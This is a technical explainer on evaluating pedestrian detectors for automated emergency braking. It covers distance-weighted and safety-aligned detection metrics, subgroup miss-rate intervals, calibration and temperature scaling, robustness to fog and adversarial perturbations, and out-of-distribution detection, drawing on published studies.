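|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians (200) | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| Far pedestrians (800) | 60 (7.5%) | 96 (12%) |
| All pedestrians (1,000) | 80 (8%) | 100 (10%) |

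If both detectors produce similar numbers of false alarms, P will normally have the higher average precision, although it misses five times as many of the people the car is about to reach. Q's misses at long range do no harm as long as it detects those people before the car is within 30 m of them. The difference at close range is unlikely to be due to chance, because a paired test of 20 misses against 4 gives a p-value of about 0.002 even if the two detectors never missed the same nearby pedestrian.

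The team could count each near miss as w far misses. P's total is then 20w + 60 and Q's is 4w + 96, so Q is better whenever w is above 2.25. People who disagree about whether a near miss is five or fifty times as bad as a far miss would still both choose Q.

But a formula can set the weight too low. One common formula weights each person by the inverse of their distance. If the near pedestrians are 15 m away and the far ones 60 m, missing a near pedestrian counts four times as much as missing a far one, and Q has the lower (better) score. If the distances are 25 m and 50 m, it counts only twice as much, and P has the lower score, 100 to Q's 104.

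Average precision also includes results at confidence thresholds that the car can never use. At 0.001 false positives per image, a detector produces about one false box in 1,000 images. If those images contain 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 180 of them, its precision is 99.4%. Its results at thresholds where precision drops to 90% or 50% change its average precision but don't affect braking.

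### A measure that follows the hazard

For emergency braking, the team can count what matters more directly:

1. Set each candidate's confidence threshold so that it meets the limit on false alarms.
2. Run the validation drives through the detector and the braking logic, image by image.
3. For each encounter, record the distance at which the system confirms the pedestrian.
4. Count the encounters in which confirmation comes too late, and estimate the impact speed for each.
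5. Count false stops separately.

This measure does not need to be weighted by distance, because failing to detect a distant pedestrian counts only if the failure lasts until the pedestrian is near. A slightly late detection and a complete miss result in different impact speeds, so the measure also separates these two cases.

Recorded drives contain few pedestrians in real danger, because the human driver slowed down or steered around them. The team can include in the evaluation everyone who could have reached the car's path, and calculate what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety score that treats pedestrians as fully critical within the distance they could cover in four seconds, about 5 to 6 m at walking pace. This allows for people who suddenly change direction. But a car at 50 km/h covers 6 m in less than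 half a second, so for emergency braking the distance must also depend on the car's speed.

### Boxes that are too far away

A detector can find a pedestrian and still cause a late stop by misplacing them. If the braking logic uses the height of the bounding box to estimate distance, a box 10% too short makes a person at 30 m seem 33 m away. A box 10% too tall makes them seem 27 m away, and the car brakes slightly early. The overlap with the correct box is about 0.9 in both cases, so the usual matching rule treats the two errors alike.

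Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use this difference to score 3D detectors, which report a box in space with a position, size and direction. They tested nine on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore with ten classes of object. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a detection counts as correct on nuScenes if its centre is close enough to the real object's on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The benchmark averages precision over these limits and over the classes to get mAP. Its main score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), also includes five average errors, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is moving:

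NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))]

The benchmark excludes objects that returned no radar or lidar signal (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), so missing a pedestrian who appears only in the camera images does not lower a detector's score.

NDS gives the same score to a box 2 m too near and a box 2 m too far. Liao and colleagues add a score called USC, for "uncompromising spatial constraints". The reported box should cover the whole object as seen from the car, and it should be no farther away than the object. For each detected object, USC multiplies two numbers:

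- the share of the object's outline, as seen from the car, that the reported box covers
- the true distance divided by the reported distance, averaged over the nearest point and the two outer corners, with each ratio capped at 1.

Suppose an object is 20 m straight ahead and the detector reports a box of the right size at 22 m. The box looks smaller than the object and covers (20/22)², or 83%, of its outline. The distance ratio is 20/22, or 0.91, so USC is about 0.75. A box at 18 m would score 1. The distance formula printed in the 2026 paper does not penalise boxes for being too far away, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. A team that wants to use the score should take the formula from *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

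The combined score, NDS-USC, is the mean of NDS and the average USC over all classes. An undetected pedestrian has no box for USC to assess, so misses lower NDS-USC only through mAP, which makes up a quarter of it. Because pedestrians are one of ten classes, a 20-point fall in their average precision would lower NDS-USC by only half a point if nothing else changed. A detector that reports every object 3 m too near also gets a full USC score, although this error could cause ghost braking. NDS-USC is therefore better suited to comparing how detectors place their boxes than to deciding whether a detector is fit to control an emergency brake.

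### Which detectors change rank

The nine detectors were four that use cameras, three that use lidar, and two versions of BEVFusion, one with lidar alone and one with lidar and cameras. Liao and colleagues show the scores in a chart without giving the values. They name BEVFusion and PGD, a convolutional camera detector, as strong on the usual measures but weaker on USC. They write that apparent gains "may diminish" on NDS-USC, which is a weaker claim than saying the ranking reverses.

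Their figures for a second experiment include a tiny reversal. PETR, a transformer camera detector, beat PGD by more than three points on NDS but scored 64.10 to PGD's 64.19 on NDS-USC. These scores are averages of three training runs, and such a small gap could be chance. After both detectors were trained further with a loss that weights the near side of each object more heavily, PGD led 65.36 to 64.79 on NDS-USC but still trailed on NDS. In their 2022 study, PGD also scored worse on USC than its predecessor FCOS3D for objects within 10 m, despite higher mAP and NDS.

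A clearer change appears when Liao and colleagues test one detector design with different sensors, some of them mounted beside the road. The scores below are mAP from the car's viewpoint, first with the usual overlap rule and then with a rule that gives more weight to the near side of each object:

| Sensors | Usual rule | Near-side rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car: lidar | 57.0 | 55.1 |
| Car: lidar and camera | 61.9 | 60.9 |
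| Car and roadside: lidar | 67.5 | 55.8 |
| Car and roadside: lidar and cameras | 71.1 | 68.4 |

The version with lidar on both the car and the roadside ranks second under the usual rule but third under the near-side rule, because it tends to place objects slightly too far from the car. The version with all the sensors ranks first under both rules.

Liao and colleagues also added their near-side loss to SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. Across ten training runs, the average collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that chose by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The result is weaker evidence than a driving test, because nuScenes is a set of recordings in which other road users cannot react to the planned path.

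### How well the scores predict collisions

Liao and colleagues support NDS-USC with a simulation from their 2022 study. A car drove itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path, and it braked fully if the detector reported an object within braking range. They ran 100 simulations with each of 12 trained models and correlated the collision rates with four scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the collision rate lie exactly on a straight line:

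| Score | Correlation with collision rate (sign ignored) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Average USC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Liao and colleagues were testing their own score, on a single low-speed task. With only 12 models, the correlations are imprecise. Even if the models were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS. But ten of the 12 were copies of PGD with different further training, so they were not independent, and the experiment provides little evidence for choosing between architectures.

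An alternative is to judge a detector by how its errors change the car's plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. They then measure how much the two sets of predicted positions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a simplified case, suppose the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9 when it knows about a pedestrian and 0.2 when the detector misses them:

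0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

If the detector misses someone so far away that the plan does not change, the divergence is zero. Philion and colleagues found that non-experts agreed with this measure significantly more often than with the existing ones.

However, the score depends on the planner. If the planner gives too little weight to pedestrians, missing them would barely worsen a detector's score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises developers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner.

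Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared measures that others had proposed. They trained eight lidar architectures, saved each one halfway through and at the end of training, and let the 16 resulting models drive 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The correlations with the number of collisions were:

| Measure | Correlation with collisions (sign ignored) |
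|---|---|
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

Plain average precision did almost as well as NDS and much better than the two planner-based measures. Schreier and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on planner-based measures alone, although their study used only one planner and did not test Philion and colleagues' divergence. Weighting by distance predicted collisions better but correlated less with overall driving performance, which also depends on completing the route.

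These results are a good reason to use average precision for a first selection, especially since calculating the scores took about four minutes, while a simulated driving test took three days. They are less helpful for ranking close rivals such as A, B and C. Half the models had received only half the training, which probably increased the differences in quality and made a high correlation easier to get. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores from the same simulated drives in which they counted the collisions, so the correlation is likely to be weaker for a team that scores its detector on old recordings.

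### When a safety score confirms the usual winner

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) compares three detectors that were available by 2018. Its safety score starts from detection accuracy and box overlap, and falls if a detector reports relevant objects late or misses one the car could hit. The worst such miss in each image multiplies the score by 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on the likely injury. In one scene, a detector found five of nine objects without a false alarm, but its safety score was zero because it missed a cyclist the car could have killed.

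The table gives mAP first and the safety score second. KITTI is a set of real driving recordings, and the other three scenes are virtual:

| Detector | KITTI | Motorway | Crossing | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

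On KITTI, RRC has the highest mAP and the highest safety score, so both measures lead to the same choice. The other two networks change places, but only by 0.02. On the virtual motorway, RRC has the lowest mAP and the highest safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that it found the fewest objects but the most that mattered for a collision. It is still not safe, because all three motorway safety scores are in the lowest band of the paper's scale, which means a high risk of a fatal accident. On the country road, RRC wins by 0.01, but the scene has only two objects.

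In later work on 159 simulated accident scenarios, Gamerdinger and colleagues found that safety and accuracy scores agreed in most cases. In one exception, a car approached undetected from the left. Over 28 images, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The detections came from a statistical model of a lidar sensor instead of a neural network, so the experiment tested the scores but did not compare real detectors. Still, it suggests that the team should examine individual dangerous encounters even when the average scores agree.

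### Errors in segmentation

Some safety functions use segmentation instead of boxes, for example to find the free road ahead. The usual score is the share of pixels with the correct class, which treats a thin line of errors around a car like a solid patch of the same size in the middle of the lane. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a check with three steps:

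1. Ignore errors outside a critical region, which they set as the bottom centre of the image, 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
2. Ignore errors on the edges of objects, where a pixel has merely received the class on the other side of the edge.
3. Report the image as unsafe if at least half the pixels are still wrong in any square of 20 × 20 pixels or more.

In Cheng and colleagues' example, an image with 86% of its pixels correct is unsafe and one with 84% correct is safe. They showed only two images and tested one network, so we can't tell from the example how often the ranking of two architectures would change. The settings also need to be chosen carefully, because a pedestrian about to enter the road from the side may be outside the critical region, and someone far away may be too narrow to fill half of a square, although they mention tall rectangles as an alternative.

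### Minimum scores for groups of people

Even a measure based on dangerous encounters can hide a weakness if one group makes up only a small part of the data. The team can require every candidate to meet a minimum score for children, at night and for partly hidden pedestrians, whatever its average. These invented results are for one candidate on 2,000 validation encounters:

| Group | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
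|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Children | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 2.4–9.0% |
| Children at night | 30 | 3 | 10.0% | 2.1–26.5% |
| Partly hidden children at night | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0–46% |

The candidate meets the 2% limit on average but clearly fails it for children, whom it misses nine times as often as adults. In the last row, the true miss rate could be almost one in two, even though the test recorded no misses. The team should therefore compare the whole interval with the limit for each result. The candidate passes if the interval is entirely below the limit and fails if it is entirely above. If the interval contains the limit, the team does not have enough evidence to decide.

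Small groups are even less useful for comparing two candidates. A paired test at the usual cut-off of 0.05 can show a difference only if one candidate misses at least six people whom the other finds. Among 30 children at night, six misses are a difference of 20 percentage points in the miss rate. Holding out each fifth of the development drives in turn would raise the number of such encounters from 30 to about 150, just enough to show a miss rate below 2% if the candidate misses nobody.

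More groups also mean more false rejections. If a good candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it will fail at least one 40% of the time. The team should choose a few groups from the hazard analysis before it sees any results, and its annotators need to label those groups. In nuScenes, for example, every object has a label for how much of it the cameras can see, so researchers can report results for hidden pedestrians separately.

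The team also needs a rule for groups with no test examples. Liao and colleagues found no construction vehicles within 10 m of the car in their nuScenes test. By default, the benchmark gives every detector the worst score for a missing class, which makes them all look weaker than they are. Liao and colleagues left the class out, which is fairer for ranking but hides the gap in the test data. For a safety decision, the team should write "no evidence" in that group's row and treat the group as untested.

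### Disputable weights

A reasonable objection to safety scores is that their weights are value judgements presented as measurements. Volk and colleagues chose their factors of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 largely by dividing the range into four levels, and different factors could change a close ranking. Gamerdinger and colleagues used accident statistics, which looks more objective. Older people are more likely to be seriously injured, so the formulas give a missed 80-year-old a severity of 0.74 at 50 km/h and a missed eight-year-old 0.50. The statistics may be sound, but many people would object to a score that rates overlooking a child as less serious.

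Unweighted scores also involve judgements, because they count every class and every distance equally. People criticise this choice less because it is the default, but for an emergency brake it is harder to defend than a distance limit based on how quickly the car can stop.

The team can reduce the effect of such judgements by applying weights only to candidates that already meet every limit. It should agree on the weights in advance and report the unweighted counts as well. It can also calculate the weight at which the ranking changes, which is 2.25 for P and Q. The exact weight does not matter if every value the safety engineers consider reasonable gives the same ranking. Otherwise, the engineers cannot use the score to choose between the candidates and have to state openly which error they consider worse.

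## Calibration, robustness and unfamiliar inputs

Late detections and false stops measure how each candidate performs on the team's own drives at one confidence threshold. The team also needs to know whether the braking logic can rely on each candidate's confidence scores, and how each candidate behaves in fog, under deliberate attack, and when the input contains something absent from its training data.

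### Expected calibration error

Braking logic may do more than compare the detector's confidence with a threshold. It might combine that confidence with the radar's, or brake gently at 0.5 and fully at 0.9. Both uses require the detector to be well calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort n boxes into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct:

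ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

nᵢ is the number of boxes in bin i. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 boxes. For simplicity, all boxes in a bin have the same confidence. The last column shows the confidence after temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

| Confidence | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
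| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Before scaling, this gives:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075

The detector is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points on average.

A detector with a low ECE can still be poor. If this detector gave every box a confidence of 0.715, the overall share of correct boxes, its ECE would be zero, but the braking logic could not use confidence to distinguish a near-certain pedestrian from a doubtful one. ECE also excludes missed pedestrians, because they have no box and therefore no confidence.

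The result depends on the number of bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins hold so few boxes that chance alone produces gaps. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of one convolutional design and found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate versions had a higher or lower ECE. The team should use the same bins for every candidate and repeat the comparison with a different number of bins.

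### Temperature scaling

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues suggested temperature scaling, a simple correction for overconfidence. A detector with a single class computes a raw score z for each box and converts it into a confidence, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides every z by the same number T before this conversion. A T above 1 moves all confidences towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct answers on held-out data most probable, without changing the network's weights.

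In the example, the best T is about 1.4, which halves the ECE to 0.038. A single temperature can correct general overconfidence but not every pattern of error, and the lowest bin gets slightly worse. Its confidence was already below 0.5, so scaling raises it to 0.46, although only 35% of the boxes in that bin are correct.

For a detector with one class, temperature scaling doesn't change how the boxes rank by confidence. If the team lowers its threshold from 0.60 to 0.57 to match the scaled scores, the car brakes for the same boxes as before. Temperature scaling therefore can't recover a missed pedestrian without causing more false alarms.

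The team should fit T on some drives and measure ECE on others. Minderer and colleagues used a fifth of their validation images for fitting and the rest for measuring.

Candidates are best compared after scaling, because a training method can make a network appear better calibrated than it is. Minderer and colleagues found that networks trained with label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below certainty, had the lowest ECE on corrupted images before scaling. After scaling, a network trained without label smoothing did better at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had only made the networks less confident in general, which happened to suit harder images.

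### Fog, attacks and new places

Robustness to corruptions is a network's ability to handle images damaged by fog, blur, noise and similar effects. Researchers often test it on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths each. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's accuracy on the damaged images by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio can mislead. A network that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.80 and one that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, although the second is more accurate on both sets of images. For a brake, the team should compare the networks' miss rates in fog directly.

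Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand changes that someone has designed to cause an error. A simple attack calculates, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's loss L, and then moves all pixels by a small step ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Hesse and colleagues used this attack with a step of 8/255 of the brightness range, and a stronger attack that repeats the step ten times. The choice of attack matters, because a tougher test called AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without special training below 10% accuracy.

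Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates this worst case from probabilistic robustness, which is the share of random changes within a given distance of the input that leave the output unchanged. If three in 10,000 random changes make the network miss a pedestrian, probabilistic robustness is 0.9997, but an attacker needs to find only one of the three. Zhao links the worst case to security and the probability to safety, and stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. This division is sensible for emergency braking because disturbances such as raindrops are not chosen to cause errors. However, the random changes must resemble real ones, such as dirt on the windscreen. The next section covers formal proofs that no change of a given size can alter an output.

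Robustness to new domains concerns larger differences, such as another country or a new camera. Hesse and colleagues tested it with drawings, outlines and silhouettes of ImageNet objects, which have little to do with roads. The team could instead exclude one town from training and compare the candidates on data from that town.

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Across all their networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant relation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either corruptions or new domains. Among the convolutional networks alone, the relation was negative.

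### Tests with unfamiliar inputs

A robust network still gives the right answer in difficult conditions. If an object belongs to none of the network's classes, however, no correct answer is available, and the system should recognise that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and SMIRK's second network performs it.

A test of how well a system detects unfamiliar images needs a set of familiar images, a set of unfamiliar ones and a method that scores how unusual each image is. One such method, the Mahalanobis distance, compares an image's features with the average features of each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. With a single feature, the squared distance is (feature − mean)²/variance, so an image whose feature is three standard deviations from the mean scores 9.

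Researchers usually report two results:

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- FPR95 is the error rate on one set when the threshold handles 95% of the other set correctly. Conventions differ on which set is held at 95%, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

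At ten images a second, a system that correctly accepts 95% of familiar images would still reject one every two seconds on average. The team should measure performance at the rejection rate the brake can tolerate.

The choice of unfamiliar images matters just as much. *Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (2023) lists common choices for ImageNet networks, including wildlife photographs, scenes and textures. Statues and reflections look more like people, so they are more likely to fool a braking system. The test should also include unusual pedestrians, such as the construction worker in SMIRK's tests, because the car must still brake for them.

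Even good methods make many errors. In *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), the best method tested on Swin-T, a small transformer, had an average FPR95 of about 44%.

The choice of backbone affects how well a system detects unfamiliar images, but a backbone's accuracy does not reliably predict this. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) reports that more accurate backbones were better at detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that an accuracy advantage of more than ten points often brought no improvement. The scoring method may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2025 paper, scoring with a modified distance greatly improved detection for two backbones not fine-tuned on ImageNet, which in some cases matched or beat their fine-tuned versions.

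No method is best everywhere either. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 methods and found that their ranking changed with the dataset. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found something similar for backbones trained on images and text, some of which rejected wildlife photographs very well but textures less well. In medicine, *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) describes the choice of backbone as crucial. The team should therefore test each candidate network with the method it would use in the car.

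### Nine qualities of 326 image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues tested 326 published ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities. Five of them are accuracy, calibration error and the three kinds of robustness. The others are:

- class balance, or how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes
- object focus, or how little accuracy suffers when the background changes
- shape bias, or how often a network follows shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin
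- the number of weights, as a rough guide to computing cost.

Object focus matters for braking because a detector that relies on pavements and crossings to recognise people might miss someone walking along a motorway. A stronger shape bias does not always help, since some tasks depend on texture.

Most of these qualities improved together. More accurate networks tended to be more robust to attacks and new domains, with better object focus and a stronger shape bias. They also had much better class balance, so a high average accuracy did not usually come at the expense of the weakest classes, which is a point in favour of choosing by accuracy. More accurate networks also tended to be larger.

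Calibration was the main exception, and the paper reports it inconsistently. One passage states that accurate networks were significantly better calibrated, but another omits accuracy from the list of qualities significantly related to calibration. When convolutional networks and transformers were considered separately, the relation between accuracy and calibration was not significant in either group, and it had opposite signs in the two.

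Hesse and colleagues compared matched groups of networks to see what causes the differences. The table shows the averages before and after each change. Robustness is relative to accuracy on ordinary images. Their calibration error combines ECE with a class-by-class measure, so the figures are far smaller than ordinary ECE values.

| Change | Accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | New domains | Calibration error |
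|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional: larger training set | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Transformer: larger training set | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Training on attacked images | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
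| 600-epoch recipe from *ResNet strikes back* | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
| Vision-language network | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
| Convolutional → transformer | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.0048 → 0.0046 |

Choosing a network by accuracy alone can mean missing a loss of robustness. The 600-epoch recipe raised average accuracy by one point but almost eliminated robustness to corruptions. That drop is so large that a team should repeat the test before relying on it, since a mismatch in how the images were prepared could have a similar effect. The apparent gain against attacks is also doubtful, because the same networks improved only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack.

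Vision-language networks learn from images paired with text and can classify without training on ImageNet's labels. They did as well on drawings and silhouettes as on photographs, but their calibration error was nearly eight times as high.

### Architecture or training data

The last row of the table seems to favour transformers. At equal accuracy, they had better averages on every other quality Hesse and colleagues compared. However, only the differences in object focus and in robustness to corruptions and new domains were significant at the 0.05 level.

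However, the transformers' advantage is about as large as the effect of more training data. Switching from convolutional networks to transformers raised the score for corruptions by 0.07 and for new domains by 0.08. Training transformers on the larger set raised the same scores by 0.06 and 0.08. Hesse and colleagues matched the networks by size and tried to balance the training methods, but they caution that they controlled this comparison less well than the others. They also note that more of the newer transformers were trained on the larger set, so part of the transformers' advantage could come from the data.

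The same caution applies if candidate A proves better than C in fog. The team can check whether the pre-training images explain the difference by starting all three candidates from backbones pre-trained on the same images, as in the accuracy comparison.

The evidence that architecture matters is better for calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that two non-convolutional designs were among the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. The calibration of these two designs also deteriorated more slowly on corrupted images. Pre-training did not explain the difference. Pre-training the same convolutional network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images gave expected calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling.

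This contradicts the first two rows of the table, where a larger training set nearly halved the calibration error. Minderer and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the data better, because it uses one model family and includes runs that changed only the number of images. Some of Hesse and colleagues' pairs also differ in training recipe. For example, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with one that another group had trained on the larger set using its own recipe. But Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of data on only one convolutional family, so the effect could differ for transformers.

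Hesse and colleagues also combine the nine qualities into one score. They measure how many standard deviations a network lies above or below the mean on each quality, then take a weighted average. Accuracy, calibration, class balance and size each count for a sixth, the three kinds of robustness share a sixth, and object focus and shape bias share the last sixth. The top five are three transformers and two convolutional networks, all trained partly on unlabelled images.

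In a weighted score, a strength can offset a weakness. Hiera-B, a transformer, is in the top five because of its excellent class balance, although its calibration error of 0.0130 is more than five times that of ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network with almost the same score.

The study covers only ImageNet classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues do not claim that its results apply to other tasks. They left out explainability and the detection of unfamiliar inputs because both depend on which additional method is used. They also counted weights instead of measuring running time. For a pedestrian detector, the study is useful for deciding what to test, but not for ranking A, B and C.

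### When accuracy is worth more than calibration

Minderer and colleagues asked which of two networks someone should choose for a safety-critical use if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They imagined a system that can set aside its least confident cases, as when a program refers a difficult scan to a doctor. The total cost is:

cost = (cost of an error × errors in accepted cases) + (cost of a referral × cases set aside)

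In one comparison of two convolutional networks from the same family, the larger network's error rate was eight percentage points lower, and the smaller network's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The larger network had a lower cost at every tested cost ratio as long as the system set aside no more than about 70% of cases. Other pairs gave similar results. In one pair from different families, one network's error rate was three points lower and the other's ECE was three points lower. The more accurate network still had a lower cost in most practical settings.

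If two networks refer the same number of scans, the one that makes fewer errors on the rest is the better choice. As a hypothetical example, suppose each network refers 200 of 1,000 scans, and count the harm of a referral as 1 and of an error as 10. If the more accurate network makes 60 errors on the remaining 800 scans and the other makes 90, the total harm is 800 for the first and 1,100 for the second.

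The less accurate network can do better if the system refers nearly every case to the doctor. With 900 of 1,000 cases referred, the more accurate network might make three errors in the 100 cases where it is most confident, and the other only one. If each referral counts as 1 and each error as 10, the totals are 930 and 910. Minderer and colleagues saw such reversals in only a few comparisons, and only at very high referral rates, where the program would save the doctor little work.

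Calibration could matter more if the system used a fixed confidence threshold. In the experiment, both networks set aside the same share of cases, so only the order of the confidences mattered. A hospital might instead accept every answer with a confidence above 0.9, because it considers an error ten times as bad as a referral. If a network's answers at 0.92 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one is on average twice as bad as referring the case. Temperature scaling would often correct this overconfidence, so the accurate network would still be a good choice once rescaled.

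For an emergency brake, setting a case aside is risky, because ignoring a box around a real pedestrian is a miss. It is therefore even more important that the network makes few errors to begin with. The team should prioritize fewer dangerous misses over a slightly lower ECE, provided the confidences are good enough for the braking logic.

### Whether calibration rankings carry over

Published calibration results are a poor guide to a new task. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured ECE for 39,234 small convolutional architectures, each trained separately on three datasets of small images. An architecture's ECE rank on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on a reduced version of ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, ranks on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were negatively correlated.

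Tao and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an architecture's ECE before and after temperature scaling. A team that picked the best-calibrated candidate before scaling could easily miss the one that is best calibrated afterward. Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but this pattern disappeared when they included less accurate networks.

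These findings are compatible with the stable differences between families that Minderer and colleagues report. Tao and colleagues retrained each architecture for every dataset and mostly compared close relatives, whereas Minderer and colleagues took networks already trained for ImageNet and tested them on altered images.

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a newer medical benchmark, also keeps the trained network and changes the images. It tests vision-language networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue samples. For each backbone, it ranks seven calibration methods by ECE on familiar data and again on data from another source. Across 30 such comparisons, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, and none of the correlations was significantly positive. With only seven methods, a real but moderate correlation could easily fail to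 reach significance, so the near-zero average is stronger evidence than the lack of significant results. The method that works best on familiar images is apparently no more likely than the others to work best after a shift.

The ranking of the backbones is more relevant for choosing an architecture, and it seems to hold up better. Sharifdeen and colleagues report average errors for eight backbones on retinal photographs, and the correlation between the rankings before and after the shift, calculated from those errors, is 0.64. This is only one task, and every backbone became much worse, with ECE rising from 3–7% to 13–34%. Pre-training on medical images usually helped, but one medical network had an ECE of 24% on X-rays even before the shift.

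The invented ECE results below show what this could mean for the team, which fitted T on clear-day data and used the same value for fog.

| Candidate | Clear, before scaling | Clear, after scaling | Fog, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

C looks best calibrated before scaling and level with A afterwards, but in fog its confidences are the least reliable of the three. If the braking logic uses confidences in fog, the last column should count most.

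### Repairs after training

The team should reject a candidate for a weakness only if it cannot repair that weakness at reasonable cost:

| Weakness | Repair without retraining |
|---|---|
| General over- or underconfidence | Usually, with temperature scaling |
| Wrong boxes with higher confidence than correct ones | Not with temperature scaling |
| Poor calibration in new conditions | Partly, with data from those conditions |
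| Misses in fog, or in new towns | Only by accepting more false alarms |
| Vulnerability to attacks | Rarely |
| No response to unfamiliar inputs | Partly, with an additional check |

The team can therefore correct calibration on ordinary roads by adjusting T. But if it has too little foggy video to fit a separate T, it has to choose an architecture for its calibration in fog. Using a separate T would also require the car to recognise fog reliably.

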